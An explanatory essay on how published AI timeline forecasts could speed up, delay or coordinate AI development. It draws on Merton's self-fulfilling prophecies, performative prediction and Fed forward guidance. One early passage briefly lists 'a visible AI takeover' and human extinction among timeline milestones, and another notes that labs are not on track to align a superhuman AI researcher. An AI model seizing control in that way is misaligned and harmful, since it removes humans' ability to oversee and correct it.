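# How public AI timeline forecasts may shape what labs and states do

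## What AI timeline forecasts say and who acts on them

An AI timeline forecast is a public statement of when artificial intelligence will probably reach a defined capability. It can be a date, a range of years, or a probability that the capability will exist by a certain year. Academics, forecasting websites, independent research groups and AI companies publish these forecasts. Their readers include executives, officials and investors whose decisions affect when AI reaches that capability, so a forecast may change the outcome it describes. It might push rivals to hurry, let governments put off preparing, or help competitors agree to slow down. Few researchers have measured any of these effects in AI. Economists have studied a similar problem for much longer in central banking, where officials publish statements about the likely path of interest rates and markets respond.

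The AI Futures Project, a research group that models AI progress, published *Q3.5 Timelines Update* on 10 November 2026. In it, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expected a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) at some point in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. SAR is their term for an AI so good at research that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers working without AI. They had brought their dates forward after METR, which evaluates AI systems, estimated how much AI was already speeding up development at Anthropic, a leading AI company.

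### What a forecast consists of

A timeline forecast needs a milestone, and the AI Futures Project uses more than one. Besides SAR, Lifland and colleagues forecast "Top-Expert-Dominating AI" (TED-AI), which would be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks and could automate all white-collar work. They put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at 35–65%. People who agree about what will happen can still give dates years apart if they have different milestones in mind. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) lists six events that people may mean when they talk about timelines: a system with particular capabilities, an impact on the physical world, the point after which human decisions can no longer change the course of events, the moment when AI takes over AI research, a visible AI takeover, and human extinction.

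A forecaster spreads probability over the years in which a milestone might be reached, usually keeping some back for "never". Readers mostly see one summary of that distribution, commonly the median arrival date or the modal year. The median is the date by which the forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that the milestone has been reached, and the modal year is the single most likely year. The two differ because the distributions are lopsided, since a milestone can arrive very late but not in the past. Suppose that in 2025 a forecaster gives 10% to 2026, 18% to 2027, 14% to 2028 and 10% to 2029, and scatters the remaining 48% over later years. The modal year is 2027, but the cumulative probability is only 28% at the end of that year and does not pass 50% until late 2029, which is the median.

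*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the scenario that made the AI Futures Project well known, describes superhuman AI arriving in 2027 because that was the team's modal year, the one they considered most likely. They later added a note saying that their medians were somewhat later. In April 2025, lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median for artificial general intelligence (AGI, loosely AI that can do most work at human level or better) was 2028, and his co-author Eli Lifland's was 2031. Lifland said in episode 50 of the podcast AXRP (2026) that nearly everyone on the team saw 2027 as one of the most likely years. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* explains that when the group released a new model, several newspapers compared its old modal year with the new model's central date, which made the group's views seem to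 have changed more than they had.

A date quoted from a timelines model can also mislead, because it depends on how the modeller handles the model's many uncertain inputs. Setting every input to its middle value gives one date, but running many simulations with varying inputs and taking the median result can give a quite different one. Forecasters also adjust what their models produce. For the November 2026 forecast, Lifland and colleagues tried several methods. Their main model gave a median of February 2027 for SAR after they kept only the simulated histories that matched METR's estimate. An extrapolation of how much AI company staff say AI raises their output gave mid-2028. "Likely in 2027" is the forecasters' overall judgement after considering all of these results. Mowshowitz, with much the same evidence, puts SAR in 2027 at slightly under 50%, which is close to their view but would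 not support a headline of "likely".

Some forecasts also carry an assumption about policy or circumstances, which makes them conditional forecasts. "No substantial deliberate slowdown" is such an assumption, and an unusual one, since the companies and governments who read the forecast are the people who could falsify it. Mowshowitz makes the same point when he notes that timelines become longer if the labs or governments act together to limit the pace. Conditions tend to disappear on the way to the reader. The AI Futures Project's own title for the November post was "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", with no condition in it and no probability. (An intelligence explosion is a rapid run of progress that starts once AI can improve AI.)

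### Who publishes forecasts, and the current figures

The best-known expert survey is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, 2025), whose respondents had published in leading AI conferences and journals. Half of the respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of a given milestone, and the other half gave the chance of reaching it within 10, 20 and 40 years. AI Impacts, the research group behind the survey, then fitted a smooth curve to each of the 1,714 responses on the survey's main milestone and averaged the curves. A more recent survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), draws on a standing panel of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with excellent records at predicting world events.

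Forecasting platforms and prediction markets let outsiders bet on questions or assign probabilities to them, with written rules for settling each question. Metaculus is the one people cite most often on AGI. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) found in the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that estimated AGI dates based on Metaculus's criteria had moved much closer to the present, even for questions that include a robotics requirement.

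Modellers and scenario writers, such as the AI Futures Project, extrapolate trends in computing power or in AI's contribution to research, and sometimes turn the result into a story. This group also includes the investor Nathan Benaich, whose annual *State of AI Report* ends with predictions for the next twelve months. The last of his nine predictions in October 2026 was "AGI 2027". Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Will the AGI 2027 forecast be scored?"), observes that Benaich grades his own predictions strictly each year, and that he counted two of the previous year's ten as right, five as partly right and three as wrong. But he did not define "AGI 2027", so it is hard to see how he will grade it.

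Company leaders publish the earliest dates, and they have an obvious interest in attracting money and staff. Anthropic predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, a post from late 2025, states a testable version of that prediction and gives it about a 6% chance of coming true. The leaders' overall record is better than this might suggest. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the following 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had expected much slower progress than occurred, and AI experts somewhat slower. Only the company leaders had been too optimistic, and only slightly, as what they promised in six months tended to arrive in six to eighteen.

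| Source of the forecast | Milestone | Headline figure | When the forecasters gave it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert survey (Grace and colleagues) | Machines outperform humans at every task | Median 2047 | October 2023 |
| The same survey | Full automation of labour | Median 2116 | October 2023 |
| Expert panel (Forecasting Research Institute) | AGI in non-physical work | Median 2050, if it arrives before 2100 | April–May 2026 |
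| Metaculus, from Sarma and colleagues | AGI by the platform's criteria | About five years away, down from fifty | 2025 |
| AI Futures Project (Lifland and colleagues) | SAR | Likely in 2027, without a substantial deliberate slowdown | November 2026 |
| *State of AI Report*, from Lee | AGI, with no definition | 2027 | October 2026 |
| Company leaders, from Sarma and colleagues | AGI, on varying definitions | Within one to four years | Early 2026 |

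The expert panel's median date of 2050 is conditional on the panel recognising AGI before 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute first asked whether a majority of the panel would agree by then that AGI exists, and then asked when, assuming they would. The median expert put the chance of agreement at 80%. Multiplying that by the 50% chance of arrival by 2050 gives about a 40% chance that the panel will recognise AGI by that year. The unconditional median falls somewhere in the late 2050s, since the experts put the conditional 75% mark at 2065. The multiplication is approximate because the 80% and 50% figures are medians of separate answers.

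### How the milestone moves the date

Grace and colleagues' two medians are 69 years apart, though the milestones sound nearly the same. The earlier one is for machines that outperform humans at every task, and the later one, full automation of labour, is for machines that can do every occupation. Since jobs consist of tasks, the dates should be close. Sarma and colleagues explain the gap by saying that the later milestone also requires economic deployment. That does not fit well with AI Impacts' own reading of the survey, which treats both questions as being about feasibility. Respondents to the task question were explicitly told, "Think feasibility, not adoption." Much of the gap therefore seems to come from the wording, perhaps because people think of more obstacles when they picture particular occupations than when they picture tasks in general. According to Sarma and colleagues, the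 framing of the question can move the answer by ten to fifteen years even when the definition is held fixed.

AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends quoting two points on the distribution instead of one median. Combining the forecasts for tasks and occupations, it restates the survey's result as a 20% chance of full automation by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. A reader who has seen only the median of 2047 would hardly guess that the same respondents' answers could yield a 20% chance by 2048.

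These answers are also three years old. The paper came out in a journal in October 2025, but the respondents filled in the survey in 2023. Their median for the task milestone, 2047, was already thirteen years earlier than in the 2022 round. Todd reports that in a further round in December 2024, the median researcher expected AI to solve an open mathematical problem of the Millennium Prize class in about 2054. He says AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. If the result holds, that median forecast was decades too late.

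Definitions explain only part of the disagreement. SAR is narrower than the expert panel's AGI, which must outperform the 90th-percentile professional at 90% or more of the useful tasks in every non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. A forecaster could therefore consistently expect SAR in 2027 and that sort of AGI later, but forecasters disagree about how much later. Mowshowitz thinks an SAR would build its successors quickly, so TED-AI or superintelligence would soon follow. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. The researchers broadly agreed that AI agents would grow into autonomous developers of AI but disagreed about what would come next, with academics more sceptical of explosive growth than staff at the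 leading companies. In a pilot study of a similar question, cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, specialist AI forecasters gave a median 20% chance that six years of AI progress would be compressed into two within the next few years, and superforecasters gave 8%.

### Who reads the forecasts

Sarma and colleagues name three groups who have to plan around AGI's arrival: officials who set national policy, investors who allocate capital, and laboratory leaders who plan research. The public could be added to this list. Forecasts of early arrival reach officials. Croxton (2026) reported in November, in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as 2027. The article was written for Nextgov and Defense One, news sites that cover US government technology and defence.

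The laboratories decide how fast to build the next model, how much of their staff and computing power to spend on safety, and how much research to hand over to AI. Lifland and colleagues call on them to pause across the industry, with an international agreement to follow, because they think companies are not on track to align an SAR, meaning to make its goals match what its developers intend. Investors decide whether to pay now for chips and data centres that will earn money only if progress continues. Governments decide whether to regulate, subsidise, negotiate with rivals or draw up emergency plans, and they may have little time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that if each advance in AI speeds up the next, "decades of progress could happen in years". The public decides how to vote and what work to train for, and it tends to expect slower progress than specialists do. The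 panel's median forecast for when AI would complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability was 2037 among members of the public, 2030 among experts and 2028 among superforecasters.

Sarma and colleagues say that decision-makers have historically underused forecasts, partly because a probability alone doesn't show whether a given policy would change it. They also warn that people who accept the same forecast can draw opposite conclusions from it, for example because an official and a venture capitalist may weigh security risks against innovation differently.

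Three responses matter most here. Racing means going faster, or taking less care, because a rival might get there first. Complacency means putting off preparation because the event seems distant or past warnings seem to have failed. Coordination means that rivals limit or pace their work on the understanding that the others will too. The same forecast could produce any of these, depending on whether a company believes it and how the company expects its rivals to respond. A company that expects its rivals to speed up has a reason to race, one that doubts the date has a reason to put off preparing, and one that trusts its rivals to hold back can hold back too.

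## How publishing a forecast can change the outcome

A forecast can change when AI arrives only if people believe it and respond in ways that speed up or slow down AI development. In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, the sociologist Robert Merton (1948) contrasted predicting the return of Halley's comet, which does not alter the comet's orbit, with spreading a rumour that a bank is insolvent, which can cause the bank to fail.

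Merton's fictional bank is sound in 1932. Then a rumour spreads that it cannot repay its depositors, and some of them queue to withdraw their money. No bank holds enough cash to repay everyone at once, so the queue gives the other depositors a good reason to join it, and the bank soon fails. Merton used the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" only for a belief that is false at first and becomes true because people act on it. In a footnote he used "suicidal prophecy" for the opposite case, in which people's response to a prediction stops it coming true.

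Slightly looser definitions suit AI timelines better, because a forecast can influence events whether or not it was false when made. A forecast is reflexive if publishing it changes the chance or the date of the event. It is self-fulfilling if publication moves the outcome towards the forecast, and self-defeating if it moves the outcome away.

### Causing an event or only coming before it

A forecast can be correct without having caused the outcome. In *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, a chapter in a handbook of sociology, Biggs (2011) separates such forecasts from self-fulfilling ones by asking what would have happened if people had believed something else. If a teacher's high opinion of a pupil leads to better teaching and so to better marks, a low opinion would have led to worse marks. If the pupil is simply able, the marks would have been good whatever the teacher thought. People confuse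 the two cases because they look the same from inside the classroom.

The same difficulty applies to AI, because faster progress both leads forecasters to bring their dates forward and makes AI arrive sooner. Early forecasts followed by early arrival would therefore be no evidence that the forecasts had helped. Sociologists have ways around this problem. Biggs describes experiments that choose pupils at random, tell their teacher that these pupils have unusual potential, and compare their results with their classmates' at the end of the year. Sociologists can also study cases where the belief is known to have been baseless, as with Ponzi schemes, whose early investors receive high returns only because later investors believe in them. Neither method transfers easily to AI timelines. Each milestone arrives only once, and the main companies all read much the same forecasts, so there is no comparison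 group.

Biggs adds that at least some of the people involved must misunderstand what is going on, a condition Merton left implicit. The depositors think the bank failed because it was insolvent. British drivers keep left because they expect other drivers to, and they know this is the only reason. Biggs therefore does not count driving on the left as a self-fulfilling prophecy.

### A chip industry schedule and an epidemic forecast

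Moore's law is the best-known technology forecast to have influenced its own subject, though it fits some of these definitions better than others. In April 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chipmaker Intel, predicted that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling every year. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, an online history of the prediction, he reported in 1975 that the industry had kept to it. He then lowered his forecast to a doubling every two years, after adding recent data with more microprocessors, which were somewhat less dense than memory chips.

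Over time, the chip industry began to treat Moore's prediction as a schedule. Moore said in 1996, as quoted in a RAND report by Sarma and colleagues, that such a prediction becomes "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy" once it is established, because everyone in the industry recognises that a company that leaves the curve will fall behind. In *Gordon E. Moore*, a Scientific American interview, he said the curve had particularly helped Japanese chipmakers, to whom the industry had seemed to move more or less at random. Once they saw that memory chip capacity was repeatedly quadrupling, from one megabit to four, 16 and 64, they could work out the next step as well as anyone else. The Semiconductor Industry Association, the American trade body, later used Moore's law as the baseline for its technology roadmaps, so that companies and governments could plan years ahead.

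By the looser definition, Moore's law was self-fulfilling in its later decades if chips would otherwise have improved more slowly. Moore thought the curve made companies put in the effort. He was well placed to judge, but this was an opinion, and he could not observe how the industry would have developed without the forecast. The law does not fit Merton's definition, because Moore was extending a real trend and his prediction was not false when he made it. It does not fit Biggs's definition either, because chipmakers knew that their own work was keeping the curve going. The industry's progress also influenced the forecast, which Moore changed in 1975 to match what engineers were achieving. Mollick (2006) studies how the law's wording and its influence on the industry changed over time.

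The usual example of a self-defeating forecast is one about an epidemic. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020), a machine learning paper, describes a forecast of a disease's spread that prompts drastic public health measures. The measures work, and in hindsight the forecast seems to have been far off. Suppose, with invented numbers, that epidemiologists predict 100,000 infections, the government closes schools, and 20,000 people fall ill. The epidemiologists may have exaggerated, the closures may have prevented 80,000 infections, or both may be partly true. To tell which, one also needs an estimate of what would have happened with the schools open, and critics and defenders of the forecast will probably disagree about that.

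If the epidemiologists wrote that 100,000 people would fall ill unless the government acted, the closures did not falsify their prediction, because the government did act. The AI Futures Project's forecast for 2027 is conditional in the same way, so a deliberate slowdown would not falsify it.

### Forecasts that stay correct after people react

In 1928, the economist Oskar Morgenstern concluded, roughly, that if publishing an economic forecast changes the outcome, the forecast can be right only by luck. Three economists answered him in 1954, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) recount in *Performative Prediction*, a survey of the mathematics of the problem. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954) studied price forecasts in *The Predictability of Social Events*. Herbert Simon, working separately, studied election forecasts, which can help the leading candidate if voters like to back a winner and hurt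 the leader if they prefer the underdog.

Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon showed that a forecaster can sometimes allow in advance for how people will react to a forecast. If R(F) is the outcome when the forecaster publishes F, a self-consistent forecast is one for which R(F) = F, so it is still correct after people have reacted to it. They proved that at least one such forecast exists if the outcome lies within fixed limits and R is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump.

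When a forecast is a single number, such as a candidate's share of the vote, a graph can prove that some forecast would come true even if publishing it affects the result. The graph plots the resulting share against the published share, both from 0 to 100%, with a diagonal line where the two are equal. The curve starts on or above the diagonal because the result can't be below 0%, and ends on or below it because the result can't be above 100%. If the curve is unbroken, it must meet the diagonal somewhere, and any forecast at which it does will come true.

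An invented AI example shows what this involves. Suppose people expect AI of some defined kind in 2036, and that with those expectations investors and companies work at a pace that will produce it in 2032. A trusted forecaster then publishes a date F. Everyone adopts that date, and the arrival date T becomes

T = 2032 + 0.4 × (F − 2036).

In this example, AI arrives 0.4 years (about five months) sooner for each year that the published date falls before 2036, perhaps because investors pay for data centres sooner. Nobody has measured the real figure.

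If the forecaster works out that AI is due in 2032 and doesn't publish, she is right. If she publishes 2032, the formula gives 2032 + 0.4 × (−4), and AI arrives in 2030.4. If she then corrects her forecast to 2030.4, the arrival date moves to 2029.8, and a further correction moves it to 2029.5. Each correction moves the date less, and the dates approach 2029.3, the self-consistent date, on which AI arrives if she publishes it. She could have found it at the start by setting T equal to F, which gives 0.6 × F = 1217.6, so F = 2029.3.

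Changing 0.4 to −0.4 gives the self-defeating case, in which publishing an early date slows AI down, perhaps by alarming governments into regulating. Publishing 2032 delays arrival to 2033.6, and the self-consistent date, the one that would prove correct if published, is 2033.1.

| Published date | Arrival if early dates speed AI up (+0.4) | Arrival if early dates slow AI down (−0.4) |
|---|---|---|
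| None, so people expect 2036 | 2032 | 2032 |
| 2028 | 2028.8 | 2035.2 |
| 2029.3 | 2029.3 | 2034.7 |
| 2032 | 2030.4 | 2033.6 |
| 2033.1 | 2030.9 | 2033.1 |

If early forecasts speed AI up, a forecaster who publishes 2028 when AI would otherwise have arrived in 2032 will be off by less than a year once people react. Someone looking back in 2029 will probably think her an excellent judge of AI progress, and will think less of a colleague who published 2032, although 2032 was exactly right until he published it. Merton had this in mind when he complained that the prophet will cite the course of events as proof of having been right from the beginning.

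Both self-consistent dates depend on how far people believe the forecaster. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster has to know this and everything else that determines the reaction, and that she may never learn it even if a correct forecast exists. In the AI example, if people move their expectations only halfway from 2036 to the published date, the 0.4 becomes 0.2 and the self-consistent date is 2031 instead of 2029.3.

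Palacio-Vera also divides people into "trackers", who do what they expect others to do, and "hermits", who do the opposite. Depositors in a bank run are trackers, and drivers who avoid the road they expect to be busy are hermits. He finds that in a group made up almost entirely of trackers, a forecaster whom everyone believes can make a correct public forecast even where she could not have made a correct private one, because the group brings about whatever it expects. Her reputation then matters more than her evidence. An AI company that hurries when it expects its rivals to hurry is a tracker, and one that responds by specialising in something else is closer to a hermit.

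According to *Forecasting with Feedback* (2023), an economics paper about forecasts that policymakers use, the most accurate forecast is generally biased when the forecaster cannot fully predict how the policymaker will respond. The same happens in the AI example if the forecaster thinks that the 0.4 is really either 0.2 or 0.6, with equal chances. The average is unchanged, but the date with the smallest expected squared error is now 2030. If she publishes it, AI arrives in either 2030.8 or 2028.4, which averages 2029.6, so she expects her own forecast to be about five months late. She accepts this because a date nearer to what people already believe provokes a smaller reaction, which is easier to predict.

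### When no date is consistent

The proof fails if a small change in the forecast can cause a sudden change in the reaction. Suppose governments will pause AI development if the published date is 2028 or earlier, and that a pause delays AI's arrival to 2035. If the published date is later than 2028, they do nothing and AI arrives in 2027. Publishing 2027 therefore causes a pause, and AI arrives eight years later than forecast. Publishing 2035 causes no pause, and AI arrives eight years earlier than forecast. No other date can come true, because AI arrives only in 2027 or 2035.

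A forecaster whose prediction affects the outcome can still be accurate if she publishes a probability and governments respond to it by degrees. Let p be the published probability that AI will arrive by 2028, and suppose that the chance of a pause is also p, because officials grow more willing to act as arrival looks more likely. If AI arrives by 2028 unless there is a pause, its real chance of arriving by then is 1 − p. Publishing 80% makes the real chance 20%, and publishing 30% makes it 70%. The published and real chances match only if p = 1 − p, which gives p = 0.5. In this case 50% is the only correct figure she could publish, though readers may think it means she has no idea.

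A correct forecast is possible here because governments react gradually as p rises; stating the forecast as a probability would not be enough. If governments always paused when p was above 50% and never paused otherwise, a forecast above 50% would make the real chance zero and a forecast of 50% or below would make it 100%, so again no forecast would be correct.

Critics of the 1954 proofs have concentrated on the assumption that people's reactions to a forecast are smooth. The cosmologist John Barrow argued in a 1998 letter to a newspaper that Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which Simon had used, cannot apply to discrete things such as choices. According to *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023), Richard Henshel held that smooth reactions are so unlike real social behaviour that the result rarely applies. Economists have also differed about how often correct forecasts exist. Grunberg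 (1986), in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, claimed that most self-defeating predictions have at least one correct version. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist even in a well-behaved model economy, unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

For AI, the objection is strongest where a few people make yes-or-no decisions. Thousands of investors who each shift a little money will together react almost smoothly, but a handful of governments deciding whether to pause will not. But a forecaster rarely knows exactly which date would alarm a government. If she thinks the threshold might be 2027, 2028 or 2029, her estimate of the chance of a pause changes gradually as the published date gets earlier, and a probability forecast can take that into account.

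Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proved that a forecaster can be right on average even when people react abruptly to her forecasts, if she chooses at random which forecast to publish. Suppose AI will arrive by 2028 unless governments pause development, and they always pause when the published probability is above 50%. If she tosses a coin and publishes 49% for heads and 51% for tails, then over many rounds AI arrives by 2028 in half of the cases, which matches her average forecast of 50%. Each forecast is still very wrong, since AI always arrives after she publishes 49% and never does after she publishes 51%, but a check will reveal this only if it treats 49% and 51% as quite different.

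Perdomo's forecaster doesn't need to know in advance how people will react, because she learns this from the outcomes of earlier forecasts. The upper bound on her error halves each time the number of forecasting rounds quadruples. This could help a bank that assesses thousands of borrowers, but it can't do much for someone forecasting the date of the first superhuman AI researcher, who gets only one round.

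### An accurate forecast or a good result

Perdomo's proof belongs to a branch of machine learning called performative prediction, which began with *Performative Prediction* by Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020). In its opening example, a bank uses a model to predict which borrowers will default. The bank charges higher interest to those it considers risky, and the higher payments make them more likely to default. The model has changed the behaviour it is supposed to predict, so its accuracy on past borrowers is a poor guide to its accuracy on future ones. According to *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field's methods, researchers look for models that perform well on the data their own use produces.

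Perdomo and colleagues define two ways a forecast can be good. A performatively stable forecast is the best available for the world after people have reacted to it, so a forecaster who looks at the results has no reason to change it. A performatively optimal forecast has the smallest error of all possible forecasts when each is judged against the world it would produce.

Their example of a biased coin shows that the stable forecast need not have the smallest error. To add numbers, suppose the coin would land heads 70% of the time if the forecaster said 50%, and each percentage point she adds to her forecast makes heads 0.2 points more likely. If she forecasts 70%, heads come up 74% of the time. If she forecasts 75%, heads come up 75% of the time, so 75% is the stable forecast, and its average squared error is 0.1875. If she forecasts 83.3%, heads come up only 76.7% of the time, but the average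 squared error falls to 0.1833 because her exaggeration made the coin more predictable.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call these two methods of reducing error "learning" and "steering". Learning means fitting the forecast to the world as it is, and steering means pushing the world towards a state that is easier to forecast. They compare stable forecasts to echo chambers because the evidence that comes back to the forecaster never contradicts her. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which the usual methods for finding a stable forecast lead to the one with the largest error.

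Suppose, as an extreme case, that investors fund AI in exact proportion to the published probability that it arrives by 2028, so that the true probability always equals the published one. Any published probability would then be correct. But readers would learn no more from a forecast of 50% than from a coin toss, whereas a forecast of 0% or 100% would predict the outcome every time. Perdomo's 2025 paper proves more generally that a forecast can pass every smooth check of this kind and still explain none of the variation in outcomes.

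Accuracy cannot settle which number to publish in this case, because a forecast of 0% would keep AI from arriving by 2028 and a forecast of 100% would guarantee its arrival, so both would prove correct. Perdomo notes that the forecaster can replace the measure of error in the mathematics with a measure of how desirable the outcome is. Medical predictions are often meant to improve the outcome. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives the example of doctors who predict an illness so that they can prevent it, and who presumably want the prediction to turn out wrong.

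In the earlier example where early forecasts speed up AI, a forecaster who wanted more time for safety work could publish 2040, knowing it to be wrong. AI would then arrive in 2033.6 instead of 2032. Whether she should ever do this depends on honesty and trust, which are outside the mathematics.

Perdomo and colleagues also studied forecasters who, like AI forecasters, keep correcting their forecasts as new results come in. They proved that, under certain conditions on how the forecaster measures error, the corrections settle on a stable forecast if people's behaviour is not too sensitive to the forecast. The AI dates settled for the same reason, since 0.4 is less than one. If early dates slowed AI more strongly and the figure were −1.5, a forecaster who started with 2032 would correct it to 2038, then 2029, then 2042.5, with larger swings each time. She would never reach the self-consistent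 date, 2034.4, by this method, and observers would probably conclude that she kept changing her mind.

Most work on performative prediction is about models that make thousands of separate predictions about individuals. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner contrast this with macroeconomics, where one forecast about the whole economy changes what happens. AI timelines are closer to the macroeconomic case, so the simple 1954 argument applies to them better than the newer theorems about learning from data.

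### Reflexivity in AI forecasts

Sarma and colleagues briefly discuss in their RAND report how AGI forecasts influence AGI itself. They write that optimistic forecasts, meaning early dates, bring in money and talent and give regulators a sense of urgency, which may speed up development. Pessimistic forecasts may reduce investment or encourage complacency, which may slow it. They therefore expect the figure in the worked example to be positive.

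The part about regulators is doubtful. Officials who believe AGI is two years away might subsidise it for fear of a rival country or restrict it for fear of an accident, and a restriction would make the figure negative. Sarma and colleagues allow for something like this when they add that forecasts may provoke regulatory responses with unintended effects. Investors and regulators could also react in opposite directions to the same forecast. The date would then depend on which reaction was stronger, and it might hardly move even if the forecast had greatly affected both groups.

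They do not think this influence is bad in itself. They suggest that shared AI timelines could help people coordinate safety research and regulatory preparation, as Moore's law helped companies coordinate investment. But they also see a risk of shared error, because forecasters and people at AI companies move in the same social circles and have similar incentives. If company staff take their expectations from forecasters, and forecasters then survey the staff, both groups can become more confident without learning anything new.

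The passage contains no measurement of how much any AI forecast has changed what a company or government did. Its only worked example is Moore's law, which is an imperfect analogy. A chipmaker could compare its latest product with the curve to see whether it was behind, but an AI company cannot do that with a forecast of "AGI by 2027" without an agreed definition of AGI. A closer equivalent would be a measurable trend, such as the length of research-like tasks that AI systems can complete on their own. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2025 estimate that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. If companies began to treat that curve as the pace they had to match, it could influence them much as Moore's law influenced chipmakers, whether or not they believed a particular date for AGI.

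## Forecasts and promises: forward guidance in central banking

Central banks publish statements about the future on purpose to change what people do now, whereas nobody planned for Moore's prediction to become the chip industry's schedule. A central bank's public statement about the likely future path of its interest rate is called forward guidance. Economists who study it distinguish a prediction that something will happen from a promise to do it, while AI statements often mix the two.

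### Why central banks talk about future rates

The Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank, controls a very short-term interest rate. Families buying houses and companies building factories borrow for much longer, at rates that depend on the bond market. Former Fed chair Ben Bernanke explained how short-term and long-term rates are linked in a 2013 speech, quoted in Brookings' *What is forward guidance?* (2023). Investors can hold one long-term bond or a series of short-term ones, so the long-term rate stays close to the average short-term rate they expect.

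Here is the link with invented numbers. The one-year rate is 1% today, and investors expect it to be 3% next year. Lending for one year twice would earn them about 4% in total, so a two-year bond has to pay about 2% a year to attract them. If the Fed convinces them that next year's rate will also be 1%, the two-year rate falls to about 1%. Borrowing becomes cheaper although the Fed has not touched its own rate. (Real long-term rates also include some extra pay for the risk of lending for longer.)

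In 2003 the Fed had already cut its rate to 1% and was worried that inflation would fall too low. Investors pushed long-term rates up because they were used to the Fed raising rates when growth picked up, but Fed officials thought they were mistaken. In August the rate-setting committee announced that it could keep policy loose "for a considerable period". Eight of the 18 members present had wanted to leave the phrase out. Alan Greenspan, the chair, assured a sceptic that the phrase's definition was very flexible, but the next day's Wall Street Journal headline called it a "Surprise Commitment". The Fed raised its rate in June 2004.

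Forward guidance matters more when the Fed's policy rate is close to zero, because the Fed has never cut below zero. The rate was near zero from December 2008 to December 2015, and the Fed tried several kinds of guidance in those years.

### Delphic and Odyssean guidance

In January 2012 the Fed announced that it expected exceptionally low rates until at least "late 2014". Campbell, Evans and colleagues (2012), in *Macroeconomic Effects of Federal Reserve Forward Guidance*, noted that the Fed might have been forecasting a weak economy, in which its usual way of setting rates would keep them near zero until then, or promising to keep them there even if the economy recovered sooner. They called guidance Delphic, after the oracle at Delphi, if it only forecasts, and Odyssean if it commits the speaker to a future action, after Odysseus, who had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could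 not leave the ship when he heard the Sirens.

Reading the guidance as a forecast or as a promise can lead people to do opposite things. A company that takes "late 2014" as a forecast learns that the Fed expects the economy to be weak for three more years, and may put off building a factory. If it takes the same words as a promise, it can expect low interest rates to last into the recovery, and may build now.

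Guidance also comes in three forms, which *Communication about future policy rates in theory and practice* (Moessner, Jansen and de Haan, 2015) illustrates with central banks' wording. The Fed used all three in four years.

| Form | What the Fed announced about its exceptionally low rate | When |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended | It would last "for some time", later "for an extended period" | December 2008, March 2009 |
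| Date-based | It would last at least through mid-2013, later late 2014 and then mid-2015 | August 2011 to September 2012 |
| Condition-based | It would last at least as long as unemployment was above 6.5%, if projected inflation was no higher than 2.5% and longer-term inflation expectations were steady | December 2012 |

A bank can forecast a date (Delphic guidance) or promise one (Odyssean guidance), so the form of a statement does not settle which kind it is. Moessner and colleagues see an advantage in stating conditions. When the Fed moved its date from mid-2013 to late 2014, outsiders could not tell whether it now expected a weaker economy or had become more willing to tolerate inflation. If a bank states a condition and keeps it unchanged, the expected date can move with the economy without anyone suspecting a change of policy. If a company moves its target for an AI system from 2028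 to 2029, outsiders cannot tell, as with the Fed, whether the research proved harder or the company decided to slow down. A task force of euro-area central banks, in *Rate forward guidance in an environment of large central bank balance sheets* (2022), found that conditions and dates more than 18 months away worked best.

### Why people may doubt a promise

A central bank with its rate at zero can still help the economy by promising to keep the rate low for longer than it normally would. But it will later be tempted to break this promise. Suppose cheaper long-term borrowing during the slump benefits the country by 10, and the extra inflation after the recovery harms it by 4. Making and keeping the promise then brings a net benefit of 6. Once the recovery has come, however, the country has already had the benefit of 10, and keeping the promise would only bring the harm of 4. The bank will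 do better by raising rates, unless breaking its word would damage its reputation by more than 4. Investors can work this out in advance, and if they do not believe the promise, long-term rates stay high and the country never gets the benefit of cheaper borrowing.

Economists call this time inconsistency. Odysseus dealt with it by having himself tied to the mast. Campbell and colleagues point out that a central bank cannot bind itself this way and must rely on its reputation for accuracy and honesty. Changes in a committee's membership make commitment harder still. Charles Bean, then on the Bank of England's rate-setting committee, argued in 2013 that it had no way to bind future members credibly.

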